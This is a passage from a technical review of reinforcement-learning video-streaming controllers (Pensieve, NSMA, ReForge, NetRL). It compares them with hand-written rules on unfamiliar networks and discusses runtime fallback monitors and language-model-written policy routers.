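The novelty signal checks the inputs. At each step, the monitor computes the mean and standard deviation of the last ten throughput measurements. It passes the most recent pairs to a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the training data and labels anything outside it as new. The researchers used the last five pairs for the recorded networks and the last 30 for the synthetic ones, whose high variance seemed to require a longer window. Three "new" labels in a row trigger the switch.

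The policy signal measures disagreement. The researchers trained five copies of Pensieve that differed only in their random initial parameters. Each copy gives a probability to every bitrate. The monitor discards the two copies furthest from the average and adds up how far the remaining three are from their own average $\bar a$:

$$U_\pi=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{b}a_i(b)\,\ln\frac{a_i(b)}{\bar a(b)}$$

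Here $a_i(b)$ is the probability that copy $i$ assigns to bitrate $b$. With two bitrates, if three copies all assign probabilities of 90% and 10%, the total is 0. If one copy instead assigns 10% and 90%, the total is about 1.0.

The value signal also uses five networks, but these estimate the future reward that a single Pensieve policy will collect from the current situation. The monitor again discards two estimates and adds up the distances of the other three from their mean. In the slides for a workshop talk, *Online Safety Assurance for Learning-Augmented Systems* (2020), the researchers explain that they use this design because several good policies may choose different actions in the same situation and still have similar expected rewards.

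For both kinds of disagreement, the monitor triggers when the variance of the total over the last five chunks exceeds a threshold several times in a row. If the copies disagreed strongly but by a constant amount, the variance would be zero and the monitor would not switch away from Pensieve.

### Thresholds and their cost

Requiring several warnings in a row prevents a single odd measurement from triggering a switch away from Pensieve. Suppose the novelty test has a 5% chance of wrongly labelling each step as new, independently of the other steps. In a 240-chunk video, a monitor that switches after one warning would almost certainly do so at some point, while one that requires three in a row would switch in about 3% of sessions. In practice, false alarms cluster because neighbouring windows share most of their data, so the true figure would be higher than 3%.

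The signals can be compared fairly only if their thresholds are equally strict, so Rotman and colleagues fixed the novelty detector's settings and adjusted the other two thresholds until all three versions had the same QoE under familiar conditions. This QoE was higher than BBA's but lower than that of Pensieve without a monitor. The protection therefore lowers Pensieve's QoE under familiar conditions, and a stricter threshold would lower it further.

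If the monitor lowers QoE by $c$ points in familiar sessions and raises it by $g$ points in unfamiliar ones, it improves average QoE when the unfamiliar share of sessions exceeds $c/(c+g)$. With a loss of 0.1 and a gain of 1.0, that threshold is about 9%. The experiment provides evidence about $c$ and $g$ but not about how often real sessions are unfamiliar, because the researchers chose the mix of networks.

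The three methods differ more in training time than in score. Training took less than eight seconds for the novelty detector, about eight hours for each copy of Pensieve and about four hours for each value network. At run time, all three need at most 4 milliseconds per decision, which is negligible when a player decides every few seconds.

### Which signal worked

Across the 30 mismatched pairs, all three monitors improved on plain Pensieve's minimum, mean and median. The novelty detector had the best minimum and mean. The value signal had the best maximum, probably because it let Pensieve continue on unfamiliar networks where Pensieve's value estimates still agreed. The monitor based on disagreement among policies did worst overall. Its median was slightly higher than the other two, but its mean was below that of random choice, which suggests that it missed a few very bad cases.

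Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five copies had learned different but equally good policies, so they disagreed even on familiar networks. Matching the novelty detector's score on those networks then required a high threshold, so real failures went undetected. This complicates the theory of Amir and colleagues that correct decisions tend to be alike. In video streaming, two sensible policies can differ over when to raise the bitrate, and either choice may have little effect on performance.

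Later designs keep the fallback but use it more selectively. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022) combines a detector that picks a suitable learned model for each environment with a safety monitor and a default policy for unsafe conditions. The system in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) changes the learned action only when the current state matches a known risky one. It then makes a limited correction in the same direction as a rule that succeeded under the same conditions. This correction has little effect on performance on ordinary networks, but it covers only known kinds of failure.

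### Throughput without memory

The main weakness of the 2020 experiment is its synthetic data. Only two of the 30 mismatched pairs, Norway to Belgium and Belgium to Norway, use recordings for both training and testing. The other 28 use a synthetic collection for training, testing or both, and each value in a synthetic collection is independent of the one before.

Real throughput has memory. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing TCP Throughput Stability and Predictability with Implications for Adaptive Video Streaming*, studied more than 200,000 sessions of over six minutes each from PPTV, a Chinese video service. They measured autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and a delayed copy of itself:

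$$R(\tau)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(X_t-\mu)(X_{t+\tau}-\mu)\right]}{\sigma^2}$$

where $X_t$ is the throughput at time $t$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation over the session, and $\tau$ is the delay. Autocorrelations were generally positive and fell as the delay grew. The researchers attribute this to the number of other flows sharing the busiest link, which changes only now and then. Their data are one-minute averages, much coarser than streaming decisions, but independent draws have no correlation on any time scale.

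Two sessions can have the same mean and standard deviation of throughput but different autocorrelation. In an invented example, the first session has throughputs of 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 Mbps, and the second has six values that alternate between 1 and 0.5 Mbps. Averaged over the five neighbouring pairs, the autocorrelation at a delay of one step is 0.6 in the first session and −1 in the second.

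If a simulator draws each second's throughput independently, the next second is as likely to be fast after five slow seconds as at any other time. The best policy therefore ignores recent throughput and relies on the buffer and the long-run average. On a real mobile network, a slow spell often continues, and the same policy would keep fetching chunks that are too large. A policy trained on recorded throughput may make the opposite mistake in the simulator and lower the bitrate after every slow second.

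Long outages also become very rare. If each value lasts one second, the probability of ten consecutive seconds below 0.3 Mbps under the exponential distribution in the table is $0.259^{10}$, or about one in 700,000. A phone in a lift or tunnel can easily lose its connection for that long.

The experiment therefore shows that Pensieve can fail badly after a large change in conditions, but it shows little about how often real networks cause such failures. Pensieve still beat the rules on Karma's test collection, where the change was between recorded networks and much milder. Synthetic traces don't have to be memoryless. For example, the simulator in *CausalSim* (2022) draws throughput around a mean that moves from step to step as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one, with small moves more likely than large ones.

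### Reshuffling the training data

Independent draws differ from recordings in both their values and their order, so either difference could explain a failure on them. To separate the two, He and Liu (2026), in *NSMA*, shuffled each sequence in the training recordings. This kept the same throughput values, and therefore the same mean and variance, but a fast second no longer tended to follow another fast second.

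Two learned policies were trained on the original recordings: Pensieve, and Merina, which uses meta-learning to adapt quickly to new networks. Both clearly outperformed RobustMPC, a rule-based planner, on the original recordings, but did only about as well as RobustMPC on the reshuffled ones. On FCC-18, a collection from another source with a different mean and variance, both outperformed RobustMPC by as much as they had on the original recordings.

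He and Liu call the reshuffled result a collapse, which is too strong a word for a fall to parity. Reshuffling makes the network less predictable for every policy, including RobustMPC, which forecasts from the last five downloads, but two other results count against this as the reason Pensieve lost its lead. In the 2020 experiment, Pensieve beat BBA on all four memoryless collections when it had trained on them, although BBA may be an easier opponent than RobustMPC. The modified policy that He and Liu built also ended clearly above RobustMPC on the reshuffled traces, so a lead was possible. The most direct check would be to train Pensieve on reshuffled traces and compare the two versions.

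He and Liu's experiment suggests that a statistic, autocorrelation, can reveal what breaks a policy, because reshuffling a trace changes its autocorrelation by design. They write that no statistic can reveal this, and they call everything about a trace beyond its summary statistics its "texture".

### Choosing test sets

Researchers often try to show that a streaming policy generalises by training it on one collection of network traces and testing it on several others with different names and origins. As the FCC-18 result shows, this can mislead, because a policy that depends on certain patterns over time will also pass on new collections with similar patterns. He and Liu found that earlier learned policies performed worse than the hand-written rules on HSDPA and Oboe, the two collections whose patterns over time differed most from the training data.

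Order is not the only thing that matters, though. Three further collections have much faster connections than the training data:

| Collection | Traces | Mean throughput | Autocorrelation at one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumos4G | 175 | 40.4 Mbps | 0.885 |
| Lumos5G | 121 | 522.9 Mbps | 0.900 |
| SolisWi-Fi | 80 | 24.2 Mbps | 0.197 |

He and Liu class the two Lumos collections as familiar in texture because neighbouring throughput values are strongly correlated, but the learned policies still fell far behind the rules on both. A large change in average speed can therefore cause a failure even when this correlation remains, and the average is more informative than the FCC-18 result alone would suggest. A sound set of tests would change the speed and order of the values separately, then together, and report both for every collection.

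The choice of which saved network to test is another source of bias. Training produces checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved along the way, and researchers usually test the one with the highest training score. He and Liu argue that this favours the checkpoint that relies most on patterns in the training traces. They tested every checkpoint on every collection, with 300 sessions each, and reported the whole curve. This guards against a lucky pick, but an operator still needs a way to choose one network to deploy.

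A detector that checks each measurement separately would not flag reshuffled data. The novelty detector of Rotman and colleagues might, because it uses the mean and spread of ten measurements. If a network alternates between long stretches at 1 Mbps and at 5 Mbps, most windows of ten measurements have almost no spread. After reshuffling, most have a mean near 3 and a spread near 2, a combination that is rare in the detector's training data.

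Experiments outside networking support using longer windows. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, changed only how random noise was correlated over time, not its size. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that an anomalous moment gets a higher warning score than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance. In their simplest setting, a leading detector based on one-step predictions scored 0.50 to 0.51. Their own detector, which computes many features of the last ten steps, scored 0.83 to 0.89. However, the one-step detector was usually better at detecting large, abrupt changes to a simulated system's dynamics.

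No detector yet catches every kind of anomaly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated lunar lander. Several reliably caught disturbed observations and sudden changes of regime, but delayed observations and changes in how the system responds to actions remained difficult to detect. Both can occur in networks, for example when feedback arrives late or when a server starts to treat small requests differently.

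### A rule's decision inside the network

He and Liu avoid the detection problem by giving the learned policy a rule's advice at every step. Their method, NSMA (Neuro-Symbolic Manifold Alignment), works as follows. An encoder turns recent observations into a list of 128 numbers, $\mathbf{e}$. A conventional rule looks at the same situation and picks one of the six bitrates. A trainable table then converts that pick into another list of 128 numbers, $\mathbf{G}$. The simplest version adds the two lists:

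$$\mathbf{h}=\mathbf{e}+\mathbf{G}$$

The rest of the network computes the bitrate probabilities from $\mathbf{h}$. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the usual QoE reward trains the table together with all the other parameters.

The full version lets the influence of the advice vary. It makes several copies of $\mathbf{e}$, blends them into one list, adds $\mathbf{G}$ and passes the sum through a linear layer. It then distributes the result back among the copies and adds the copies together. The weights for both blending and distributing depend on the current observations.

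Neither version forces the policy to follow the rule. After training, $\mathbf{G}$ can take only six values, one per bitrate, while $\mathbf{e}$ may grow with the input, so on an extreme network the advice could become too small relative to $\mathbf{e}$ to matter. Once the 2020 switch triggers, BBA has full control. NSMA lacks that assurance, but it does not have to recognise an unfamiliar network.

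*Loki* (2021) combined a rule with a learned policy for real-time video by converting the rule into an equivalent neural network and merging its internal features with the policy's. He and Liu present placing the rule inside the network as new, although *Loki* had already done something similar.

### Results for NSMA

The main comparison covers five collections with speeds similar to those in the training data. One is the training set itself and another appears to be its held-out counterpart, so averages across the five mix familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

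| Policy | Bitrate (Mbps) | Freezing per chunk (s) | Penalty for quality changes | QoE per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | 1.315 | 0.084 | 0.388 | 0.567 |
| RobustMPC | 1.462 | 0.116 | 0.159 | 0.803 |
| Pensieve | 1.271 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.782 |
| Merina | 1.278 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.799 |
| NSMA, simple addition | 1.344 | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.831 |
| NSMA, full version | 1.337 | 0.090 | 0.103 | 0.848 |

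With a penalty of 4.3 points per second of freezing, the score in the last row is $1.337-4.3\times0.090-0.103\approx0.85$. The full version beats RobustMPC by about 6%, despite a lower bitrate, because it freezes less and changes quality less often. Its gain over Pensieve comes almost entirely from a higher bitrate.

He and Liu count eight unseen datasets, a total that must include the held-out set and the reshuffled training traces as well as FCC-18, HSDPA, Oboe and the three fast networks. NSMA's lead over the other policies was widest on HSDPA and Oboe. On the reshuffled traces, only NSMA clearly outperformed RobustMPC.

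The rules did best on Lumos4G, Lumos5G and SolisWi-Fi. NSMA came close and far outscored the other learned policies, but the abstract's claim that it outperforms every baseline does not hold on these networks. *ReForge* (2026), a comparison across nine networks, also ranked a rule first on all three. Their average speeds are at least five times the highest available bitrate of 4.3 Mbps. This makes them easy for a rule, but a policy trained on slow networks may never have learned to stay at the highest quality.

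It is less clear why the advice helps. When He and Liu tried different rules in a plain network, QoE stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. A simple rate-based rule that scores only 0.519 by itself helped about as much as RobustMPC. The architecture mattered more. With the rate-based rule, QoE ranged from above 0.85 in Pensieve's design to worse than with no rule. So the network's performance doesn't simply reflect how well the rule performs by itself.

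In another test, He and Liu replaced $\mathbf{G}$ with random noise in a trained policy. Mild noise barely lowered QoE. They take this as a sign that the rule anchors the policy robustly, but it could equally mean that the trained policy makes little use of the rule's actual choice, at least on the traces in that test. When they removed the rule and retrained the policy, it started with a low score, which suggests that some of the benefit comes during training. They acknowledge that their analyses do not establish cause.

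They also ran the policies in an unmodified web video player on a link throttled to follow nine traces, with three random seeds each. Average QoE was negative for every baseline, including RobustMPC, and positive only for the two NSMA versions. All the policies scored lower in the player than in the simulator, and the full version of NSMA dropped the least. The player adds request delays and its own buffering behaviour. With 27 sessions per policy, their ranking is less certain than the general drop.

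## Simulation comparisons of many policies across many networks

A test of one learned policy against one rule doesn't show whether other policies would behave the same way. *ReForge*, by the same two researchers as NSMA, compares three learned policies and five rules in one simulator on nine collections of recorded networks. Each score is the average of the usual linear QoE over 8,192 simulated sessions, with a penalty of 4.3 points per second of freezing. All the policies ran on the same sessions, so none had easier recordings than the others.

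### Five familiar datasets and four unfamiliar ones

The learned policies are Pensieve, Merina and PaMoE. Merina compresses recent throughput into a short numerical description of the network and passes it to its policy. PaMoE has several small policy networks and a component that chooses among them for each decision. All three trained on the same 1,779 recordings from five datasets: FCC-16, FCC-18, Oboe, Puffer-21 and Puffer-22. He and Liu call these the 3G datasets, although the FCC recordings come from American broadband. Average speeds range from 1.4 to 6.5 Mbps.

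Four other datasets played no part in training. Lumos4G, Lumos5G and SolisWi-Fi are the fast networks from the NSMA tests, and Norway3G is a slow mobile network that averages 2.1 Mbps. The table gives mean QoE per chunk on recordings held out from training:

| Policy | Five familiar datasets | Lumos4G | Lumos5G | SolisWi-Fi | Norway3G | Mean of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (learned) | 1.584 | 2.291 | 1.179 | 1.767 | −0.465 | 1.410 |
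| Merina (learned) | 1.572 | 2.242 | 1.583 | 1.623 | −0.224 | 1.454 |
| PaMoE (learned) | 1.573 | 1.698 | 1.051 | 1.139 | −0.130 | 1.291 |
| RobustMPC (rule) | 1.368 | 2.766 | 3.808 | 2.156 | −0.592 | 1.664 |
| BBA (rule) | 1.117 | 2.263 | 3.674 | 1.333 | −0.418 | 1.382 |
| BOLA (rule) | −0.484 | 2.543 | 3.691 | 1.820 | −0.874 | 0.529 |
| FDASH (rule) | 1.342 | −3.823 | 4.026 | −13.481 | −4.983 | −1.284 |
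| Best choices in hindsight | 1.815 | 3.295 | 4.209 | 2.371 | 0.151 | 2.123 |

A learned policy came first on each of the five familiar datasets, Pensieve on three and Merina on two. RobustMPC trailed the winner on these datasets by 0.07 to 0.46 points. On the unfamiliar datasets, a learned policy came first only on Norway3G. RobustMPC came first on Lumos4G and SolisWi-Fi, and FDASH on Lumos5G.

The learned policies' scores on familiar test data did not predict how differently they would perform on other networks. At the end of training, the three policies averaged 1.635, 1.641 and 1.635 on held-out familiar recordings, a spread smaller than the typical difference between two training runs of the same design. On SolisWi-Fi, however, Pensieve scored 0.63 points more than PaMoE, and on Norway3G PaMoE scored 0.34 more than Pensieve. This resembles underspecification, except that the policies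 differ in design as well as in their random seeds.

The ranking of the three designs on unfamiliar networks could also be partly luck, because He and Liu tested only one trained model of each. They kept the checkpoint that scored highest on familiar data, a practice they criticised when they introduced NSMA. RobustMPC beats all three designs by more than two points on Lumos5G, so its lead is much less likely to depend on the choice of checkpoint.

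### A rule that did worse than the neural networks

FDASH had the best score on Lumos5G but also the worst score in the table. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a condition such as "the buffer is low" can be partly true. Nine rules turn the buffer level and its latest change into a factor, which FDASH multiplies by a smoothed throughput estimate. It then picks the highest bitrate that does not exceed the product. However, it does not raise the bitrate while the previous buffer level is 15 seconds or less, or lower it while it predicts that at least 30 seconds of buffer will remain.

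On SolisWi-Fi, FDASH scored −13.48 per chunk, which implies three to four seconds of freezing for every four-second chunk. No learned policy scored nearly this low on any network. An operator who switched from Pensieve to FDASH for safety would have gotten far worse results on three of the four unfamiliar datasets.

The likely cause is a change in the video. On the four unfamiliar datasets, the simulator streamed the animated film *Big Buck Bunny*, whose chunks were on average 3.3 to 9.2 times as large as those of the training video at the same nominal bitrate. FDASH compares throughput with the nominal bitrate and does not account for the actual file size. For example, if FDASH picks the version labelled 4.3 Mbps on a 6 Mbps network, but the chunks are 3.3 times as large as the label implies, each second of video takes about 14.2 megabits. The download then adds only 0.42 seconds of video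 for each second played, so the buffer drains.

The connections in Lumos5G are fast enough that the larger files make little difference. On HSR, another unfamiliar dataset, He and Liu used the same video as in training, and FDASH scored 2.94, slightly above RobustMPC's 2.91. Both results are consistent with file size being the cause, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

RobustMPC avoids the problem because it plans with the actual size of every upcoming chunk. The two rules' different assumptions about the video mattered more here than whether a policy was hand-written or trained.

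BOLA's score of −0.48 on the familiar datasets is a different kind of failure. On the FCC-16 training recordings, freezing and quality changes each lowered its score by more than 1.3 points per chunk. This is consistent with BOLA's theorem, because the quantity the theorem bounds includes no penalty for quality changes.

### New network or new video

Because the video changed along with the network, the main table cannot show which change hurt the learned policies. These policies take the size of the next chunk at every bitrate as input, so the larger chunks were unfamiliar inputs regardless of the network. On HSR, where only the network changed, all three learned policies still beat RobustMPC by 0.12 to 0.13 points. But HSR averages 7.6 Mbps, which is close to the average of the fastest training dataset.

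A smaller test in a real web player separates the two changes better. He and Liu streamed one video on all nine datasets, with chunk sizes within 1.4% of those in the training video. They used three recordings per dataset and limited the player's download speed to match each recording. These are the mean QoE scores:

| Policy | Five familiar datasets | Lumos4G | Lumos5G | SolisWi-Fi | Norway3G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
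| Pensieve | 1.806 | 2.182 | 1.039 | 3.119 | 1.338 |
| RobustMPC | 1.471 | 4.131 | 4.062 | 4.103 | 1.129 |

With the chunk sizes back to normal, Pensieve still fell far behind on all three fast networks, so a new network alone was enough to reverse the ranking. Across those three datasets, RobustMPC fetched the highest bitrate for 96.5% of chunks. Pensieve's score of about 1 on Lumos5G suggests it mostly stayed at low bitrates, even though the link could have carried the highest bitrate many times over.

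Pensieve and RobustMPC both scored above 1 on Norway3G with the normal video, so the larger chunks probably explain their negative scores there in the main table. Pensieve beat RobustMPC in both tests. Norway3G's average speed lies within the range of the training datasets, so it may not have been very unfamiliar.

### How many unfamiliar sessions reverse the ranking

An operator who has to run one policy everywhere needs to know how often sessions will resemble the unfamiliar datasets. In the main table, Pensieve leads RobustMPC by 0.216 points on the familiar datasets. On the other four, Pensieve averages 1.193 and RobustMPC 2.035, so Pensieve trails by 0.842. If a share $q$ of sessions comes from networks like those four, RobustMPC has the higher overall average when

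$$0.842\,q>0.216\,(1-q),\qquad\text{that is, when } q>\frac{0.216}{0.216+0.842}\approx 0.20$$

At a share of 10%, Pensieve would still lead by about 0.11 points, but at 30%, RobustMPC would lead by about 0.10. If individual sessions follow the dataset averages, Pensieve wins most sessions in both cases but loses by larger margins than it wins by.

The 20% figure depends heavily on Lumos5G, where Pensieve trails by 2.63 points. Across the other three datasets, its average deficit is 0.25 points, and the break-even share rises to 47%. If every unfamiliar session resembled Norway3G, Pensieve would stay ahead of RobustMPC whatever the share of unfamiliar sessions, because it leads on that dataset too. The player test, which removes the effect of the larger chunks, gives a break-even share of 19%.

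The break-even share against BBA is about 47%, because BBA is weaker than RobustMPC on the familiar datasets and beats Pensieve by less on the others. He and Liu did not measure how common each type of network is among real viewers. The three fast datasets are recordings of ordinary 4G, 5G and Wi-Fi links, so for some services the "unfamiliar" networks could easily be the majority.

### Training on a wider range of networks

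One response is to add fast networks to the training data, which widens the range of conditions a policy must handle. In 2022, Xia and colleagues tested the effect of widening this range. They trained policies for video streaming, congestion control and load balancing on three ranges of simulated conditions, from narrow to wide, and tested each policy on new conditions from its own range. The learned policies' lead over hand-written rules shrank rapidly as the range widened.

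They attribute this to the batch size, which is only 20 to 50 environments per training step. When the range is wide, one batch may contain mostly slow links and the next mostly fast ones, so successive updates push the neural network in different directions. Training then converges slowly and often ends with a mediocre policy.

Policies trained on a narrow range of networks can do poorly on other networks. Xia and colleagues trained a congestion-control policy on simulated links, and it did well against BBR, a standard hand-written rule, on new links from the same range. On recordings of real cellular and Ethernet connections, it did much worse than BBR. Policies trained on either the cellular or the Ethernet recordings also did worse than BBR when tested on the other set.

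Their remedy, Genet, is a form of curriculum learning, in which the training conditions change as the policy improves. Genet describes a set of conditions by a configuration $p$, for example a bandwidth of 2–3 Mbps that changes every 0–20 seconds, with a video buffer of 5–10 seconds. It then looks for configurations with the largest gap-to-baseline:

$$\text{Gap}(p)=R(\pi^{\text{rule}},p)-R(\pi^{\text{learned}},p)$$

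Here $R$ is a policy's average reward over ten random environments with configuration $p$. One round of training works as follows:

1. The policy trains for ten iterations on the current mix of conditions.
2. A search algorithm tries 15 configurations, using the results so far to choose the next one, and keeps the one with the largest gap.
3. That configuration supplies 30% of the training environments from then on, and the old mix supplies the rest.

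Training ends after nine such changes. The rule serves only to select training conditions, and the finished policy runs without it.

The rule's score helps separate conditions that are hard for any practical policy from those where the policy could improve. Suppose that on a wildly fluctuating network the policy scores 0.2, the rule 0.2 and the best possible policy 1.5. On a steadier network the scores are 0.8, 1.3 and 1.6. The first network has the larger gap to the optimum, but much of that gap may be impossible to close without knowing the future. The rule's lead on the second network shows that a practical policy can do better there. In a similar case with two sets of video-streaming networks, Xia and colleagues found that training on the set with the larger gap to the optimum barely helped on that set and hurt performance on the other. Training on the set where the rule was ahead improved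 performance on both.

Genet raised video-streaming performance by 8–25% over ordinary reinforcement learning when the test conditions came from the same wide range as in training. Genet policies trained only on simulated conditions also did better on recorded networks than ordinarily trained ones. The method still depends on the range of conditions the engineer specifies. On one real internet path, routers could queue more packets than in any training environment, and the Genet-trained congestion-control policy did worse than the hand-written rules.

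This limit matters for the failures on fast networks. If the search range had included links like those in Lumos5G, RobustMPC's large lead on them would have made them an obvious choice for Genet. But someone would first have had to include them, and Pensieve's original training data did not.

### Rules written from familiar data alone

Another response is to keep several policies and choose between them during playback. He and Liu built such a selector, or router, for five policies: Pensieve, Merina, PaMoE, RobustMPC and FDASH. Before each chunk, the router selects one policy, which chooses the bitrate.

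Three large language models, Claude Opus 4.7, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.8-27B, wrote the router. Each model received measurements of all five policies on the five familiar datasets and wrote three versions, two as if-then rules and one as Python code. One of the Claude routers has two rules, both based only on average throughput over the latest five downloads. It uses Merina when that average is "very high" and Pensieve otherwise. Throughput becomes "very high" gradually between 5.5 and 7.5 Mbps. At 6 Mbps, "not very high" is true to degree 0.75 and "very high" to degree 0.25, so the rule for Pensieve applies more strongly.

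On held-out recordings from the familiar datasets, Claude's three routers scored within about 0.001 points of Pensieve, the best single policy there. On seven unfamiliar datasets, which include HSR and two others besides the four in the main table, all nine routers fell far below RobustMPC:

| Policy | Mean QoE on seven unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|
| RobustMPC alone | 2.53 |
| Pensieve alone | 1.99 |
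| Best of the nine routers | 2.00 |
| Worst of the nine routers | 1.82 |

The router's rules are readable, but they were based only on measurements from the familiar networks. RobustMPC and FDASH were the weakest policies in those measurements, so the data supported a router that ignored them. Claude wrote in its notes on its two-rule router that "the measurements show no state where pensieve or merina fails badly". That was true of the measurements but did not hold on Lumos5G.

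Preferring RobustMPC did not by itself give a router a good average score. Qwen's if-then rules gave RobustMPC more than a fifth of the decisions on familiar networks, which lowered their score there by about 0.1 points. The same rules had the best Lumos5G score of the nine routers, 2.79, but the worst average over the seven datasets.

He and Liu also trained a small neural network as a router, using detailed results from the same familiar datasets. On Lumos5G, it assigned 84% of decisions to RobustMPC and scored 3.76, even though RobustMPC had been among the weakest policies in its training data. But on SolisWi-Fi, it scored 1.52 points less than the best single policy. The good result on Lumos5G therefore looks like a lucky extrapolation, and an operator could not have known from the training data which outcome to expect.

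### Replaying old networks before each change

The full *ReForge* system lets the language model revise its rules after deployment. When a new network appears, the system records 16 viewing sessions on it. A simulator replays these sessions 512 times with each of the five policies and with the current rules, varying the delays slightly each time. Claude Opus 4.7 receives the results and writes a new set of rules.

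The system deploys the new rules $\pi'$ in place of the old rules $\pi$ only if they pass two checks on the $n$ networks met so far. With $Q(\pi,u)$ as the mean QoE of rules $\pi$ on network $u$, the conditions are

$$\frac1n\sum_u Q(\pi',u)\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_u Q(\pi,u)+0.01$$

$$Q(\pi',u)\;\ge\;Q_u^{\text{best}}-0.01\quad\text{for every network }u$$

where $Q_u^{\text{best}}$ is the best score that any deployed rules have reached on that network. The average must therefore rise, and no known network may lose more than 0.01 points. When the first new network joins the five familiar datasets, $n$ is 6, so a revision that helps only the new network must raise its score by at least 0.06. With nine networks, the requirement is 0.09.

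The four unfamiliar datasets arrived one at a time, starting with Lumos4G. In one run, Claude's first revision used RobustMPC instead of Merina for fast connections, which raised the Lumos4G score by 0.44 points. The early revisions also helped on datasets that had not yet arrived. Averaged over three runs, the Lumos5G score rose from 1.43 to 3.76 before the system had seen any Lumos5G sessions.

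After all four arrivals, the mean QoE over nine datasets had risen from 1.43 to 1.79, compared with 1.66 for RobustMPC and 1.86 for an operator who knew the best policy for each dataset in advance. The average on the five familiar datasets barely changed, from 1.583 to 1.581. About 90% of the total gain came after the first arrival, so most of the improvement came from learning to hand fast connections to a rule. The 2020 monitor that switched from Pensieve to BBA also handed control to a rule, but it reacted to novelty in general and had no measurements of how the rule performed on the new network.

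Several comparisons show what each part of the system contributes:

- A random search that edited the rules and faced the same checks reached 1.77, so the language model itself added only about 0.02 points. The search took 83 minutes per round and the language model under three.
- The neural router, retrained after each arrival, never passed the checks. All 24 retrained versions made at least one familiar dataset worse.
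- When He and Liu deployed the retrained neural router anyway, its average on the familiar datasets fell from 1.55 to 1.44.

The checks protect only networks that the system has already encountered. In a test with a different order of arrival, a revision for Lumos5G lowered the score on Norway3G, which had not yet appeared. The system undid the damage once Norway3G arrived, but viewers on that network would have had worse video until then. The checks also reuse the same 16 sessions given to the language model, so a revision could suit those sessions but not the network as a whole. Replaying a session with a different policy requires knowing the link's true capacity, which is available in a simulator but which a real service would have to estimate from past downloads.

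In the web player, the revised rules scored 2.52 over 27 recordings and RobustMPC scored 2.31. The difference has a standard error of about 0.10, and the revised rules scored higher on 15 of the 27. This weakly supports the simulated ranking. The gain came from the familiar datasets, where the router could use Pensieve. On the three fast datasets, RobustMPC alone was still slightly better.

### A language model as the policy

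In *ReForge*, the language model writes the rules but is not used during playback. Other researchers have made the language model itself the policy, hoping its broad training will help on unfamiliar networks. An early example, NetLLM by Wu and colleagues, converts network measurements into a form the model can process and replaces the part that produces words with one that can only output valid actions, such as an available bitrate. The model then learns from a fixed set of decisions made by existing algorithms. Wu and colleagues reported gains of 14.5–36.6% in video streaming and better performance in unfamiliar environments.

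*NetRL* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) developed this approach further and obtained a result that goes against the *ReForge* pattern. Its policy uses Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. For video streaming, the policy first learns to imitate model predictive control, the family of rules that includes RobustMPC, and then improves by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

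In that second stage, training tries every available bitrate from the same situation and follows several possible continuations, each up to four decisions long. The average return of the continuations that start with bitrate $a_i$ is its estimated value, $\hat Q(s,a_i)$. The advantage that drives learning is

$$\hat A(a_i)=\frac{\hat Q(s,a_i)-\mu_Q}{\sigma_Q}$$

where $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the mean and standard deviation of the values over all the bitrates. If three bitrates had values of 1, 2 and 6, their advantages would be about −0.9, −0.5 and 1.4, so the policy would shift towards the third. A further penalty keeps the policy close to what it learned by imitation. Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard networks on a common scale, which may reduce the conflict between batches that Xia and colleagues described.

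Peng and colleagues trained the policy on 235 broadband recordings. They then tested it, without retraining, on two sets of synthetic networks that they describe as more challenging. They also tested NetLLM, rebuilt on the same language model:

| Policy | Familiar broadband | First harder set | Second harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetRL | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| BOLA | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| NetLLM | 0.72 | about 0.40 | about 0.52 |

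The NetLLM figures for the harder sets are calculated from NetRL's reported leads of 32.5% and 30.7%. NetRL stayed ahead of BOLA on both sets, while NetLLM went from a tie with BOLA to slightly behind it. So using a language model was not enough for a learned policy to keep up with this rule. NetRL's advantage over NetLLM must come from something else, most likely its training on the results of its own decisions.

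Peng and colleagues attribute BOLA's decline to fixed rules that adapt poorly. The scores do not really support this, because NetRL lost slightly more points than BOLA on each set and about the same proportion of its score. NetRL's lead shrank from 0.17 to 0.11 on one set and 0.12 on the other, so it stayed ahead but was no less sensitive to the change.

The harder sets also don't test the kind of unfamiliarity that caused the largest failures in *ReForge*. Pensieve, Merina and PaMoE lost most heavily on fast networks, where a simple rule does well, but all three beat RobustMPC on Norway3G, the difficult slow network. A policy that does well on harder networks could still choose needlessly low bitrates on a very fast one, and NetRL's evaluation doesn't test for this.

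BOLA may also have been a weak baseline. It was competitive in NetRL's tests, but in *ReForge* its average score on the familiar datasets was below zero, far behind BBA and RobustMPC. The recordings differ, but such a large discrepancy suggests that the two teams set BOLA up differently. A lead over one version of BOLA is therefore weak evidence of how NetRL would compare with a well-tuned RobustMPC.

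The five random seeds in NetRL's evaluation changed the network conditions but not the training run, so the reported variation does not measure how much robustness would differ between training runs. Removing the language model's pre-training lowered QoE on familiar networks from 0.89 to 0.67, below BOLA. Peng and colleagues did not repeat this experiment on the harder sets, so it is unclear how much pre-training helps with unfamiliar networks.

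## Congestion control tested on emulated networks

In congestion control, several senders share a link, unlike in the video-streaming simulations, where each player had a recorded link to itself. Each sender's rate changes the conditions that the others observe, and a policy that responds wrongly to an unfamiliar network can also take bandwidth away from other people's traffic. Researchers therefore measure how senders divide a link as well as how fast each one sends data.

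### How senders share a link

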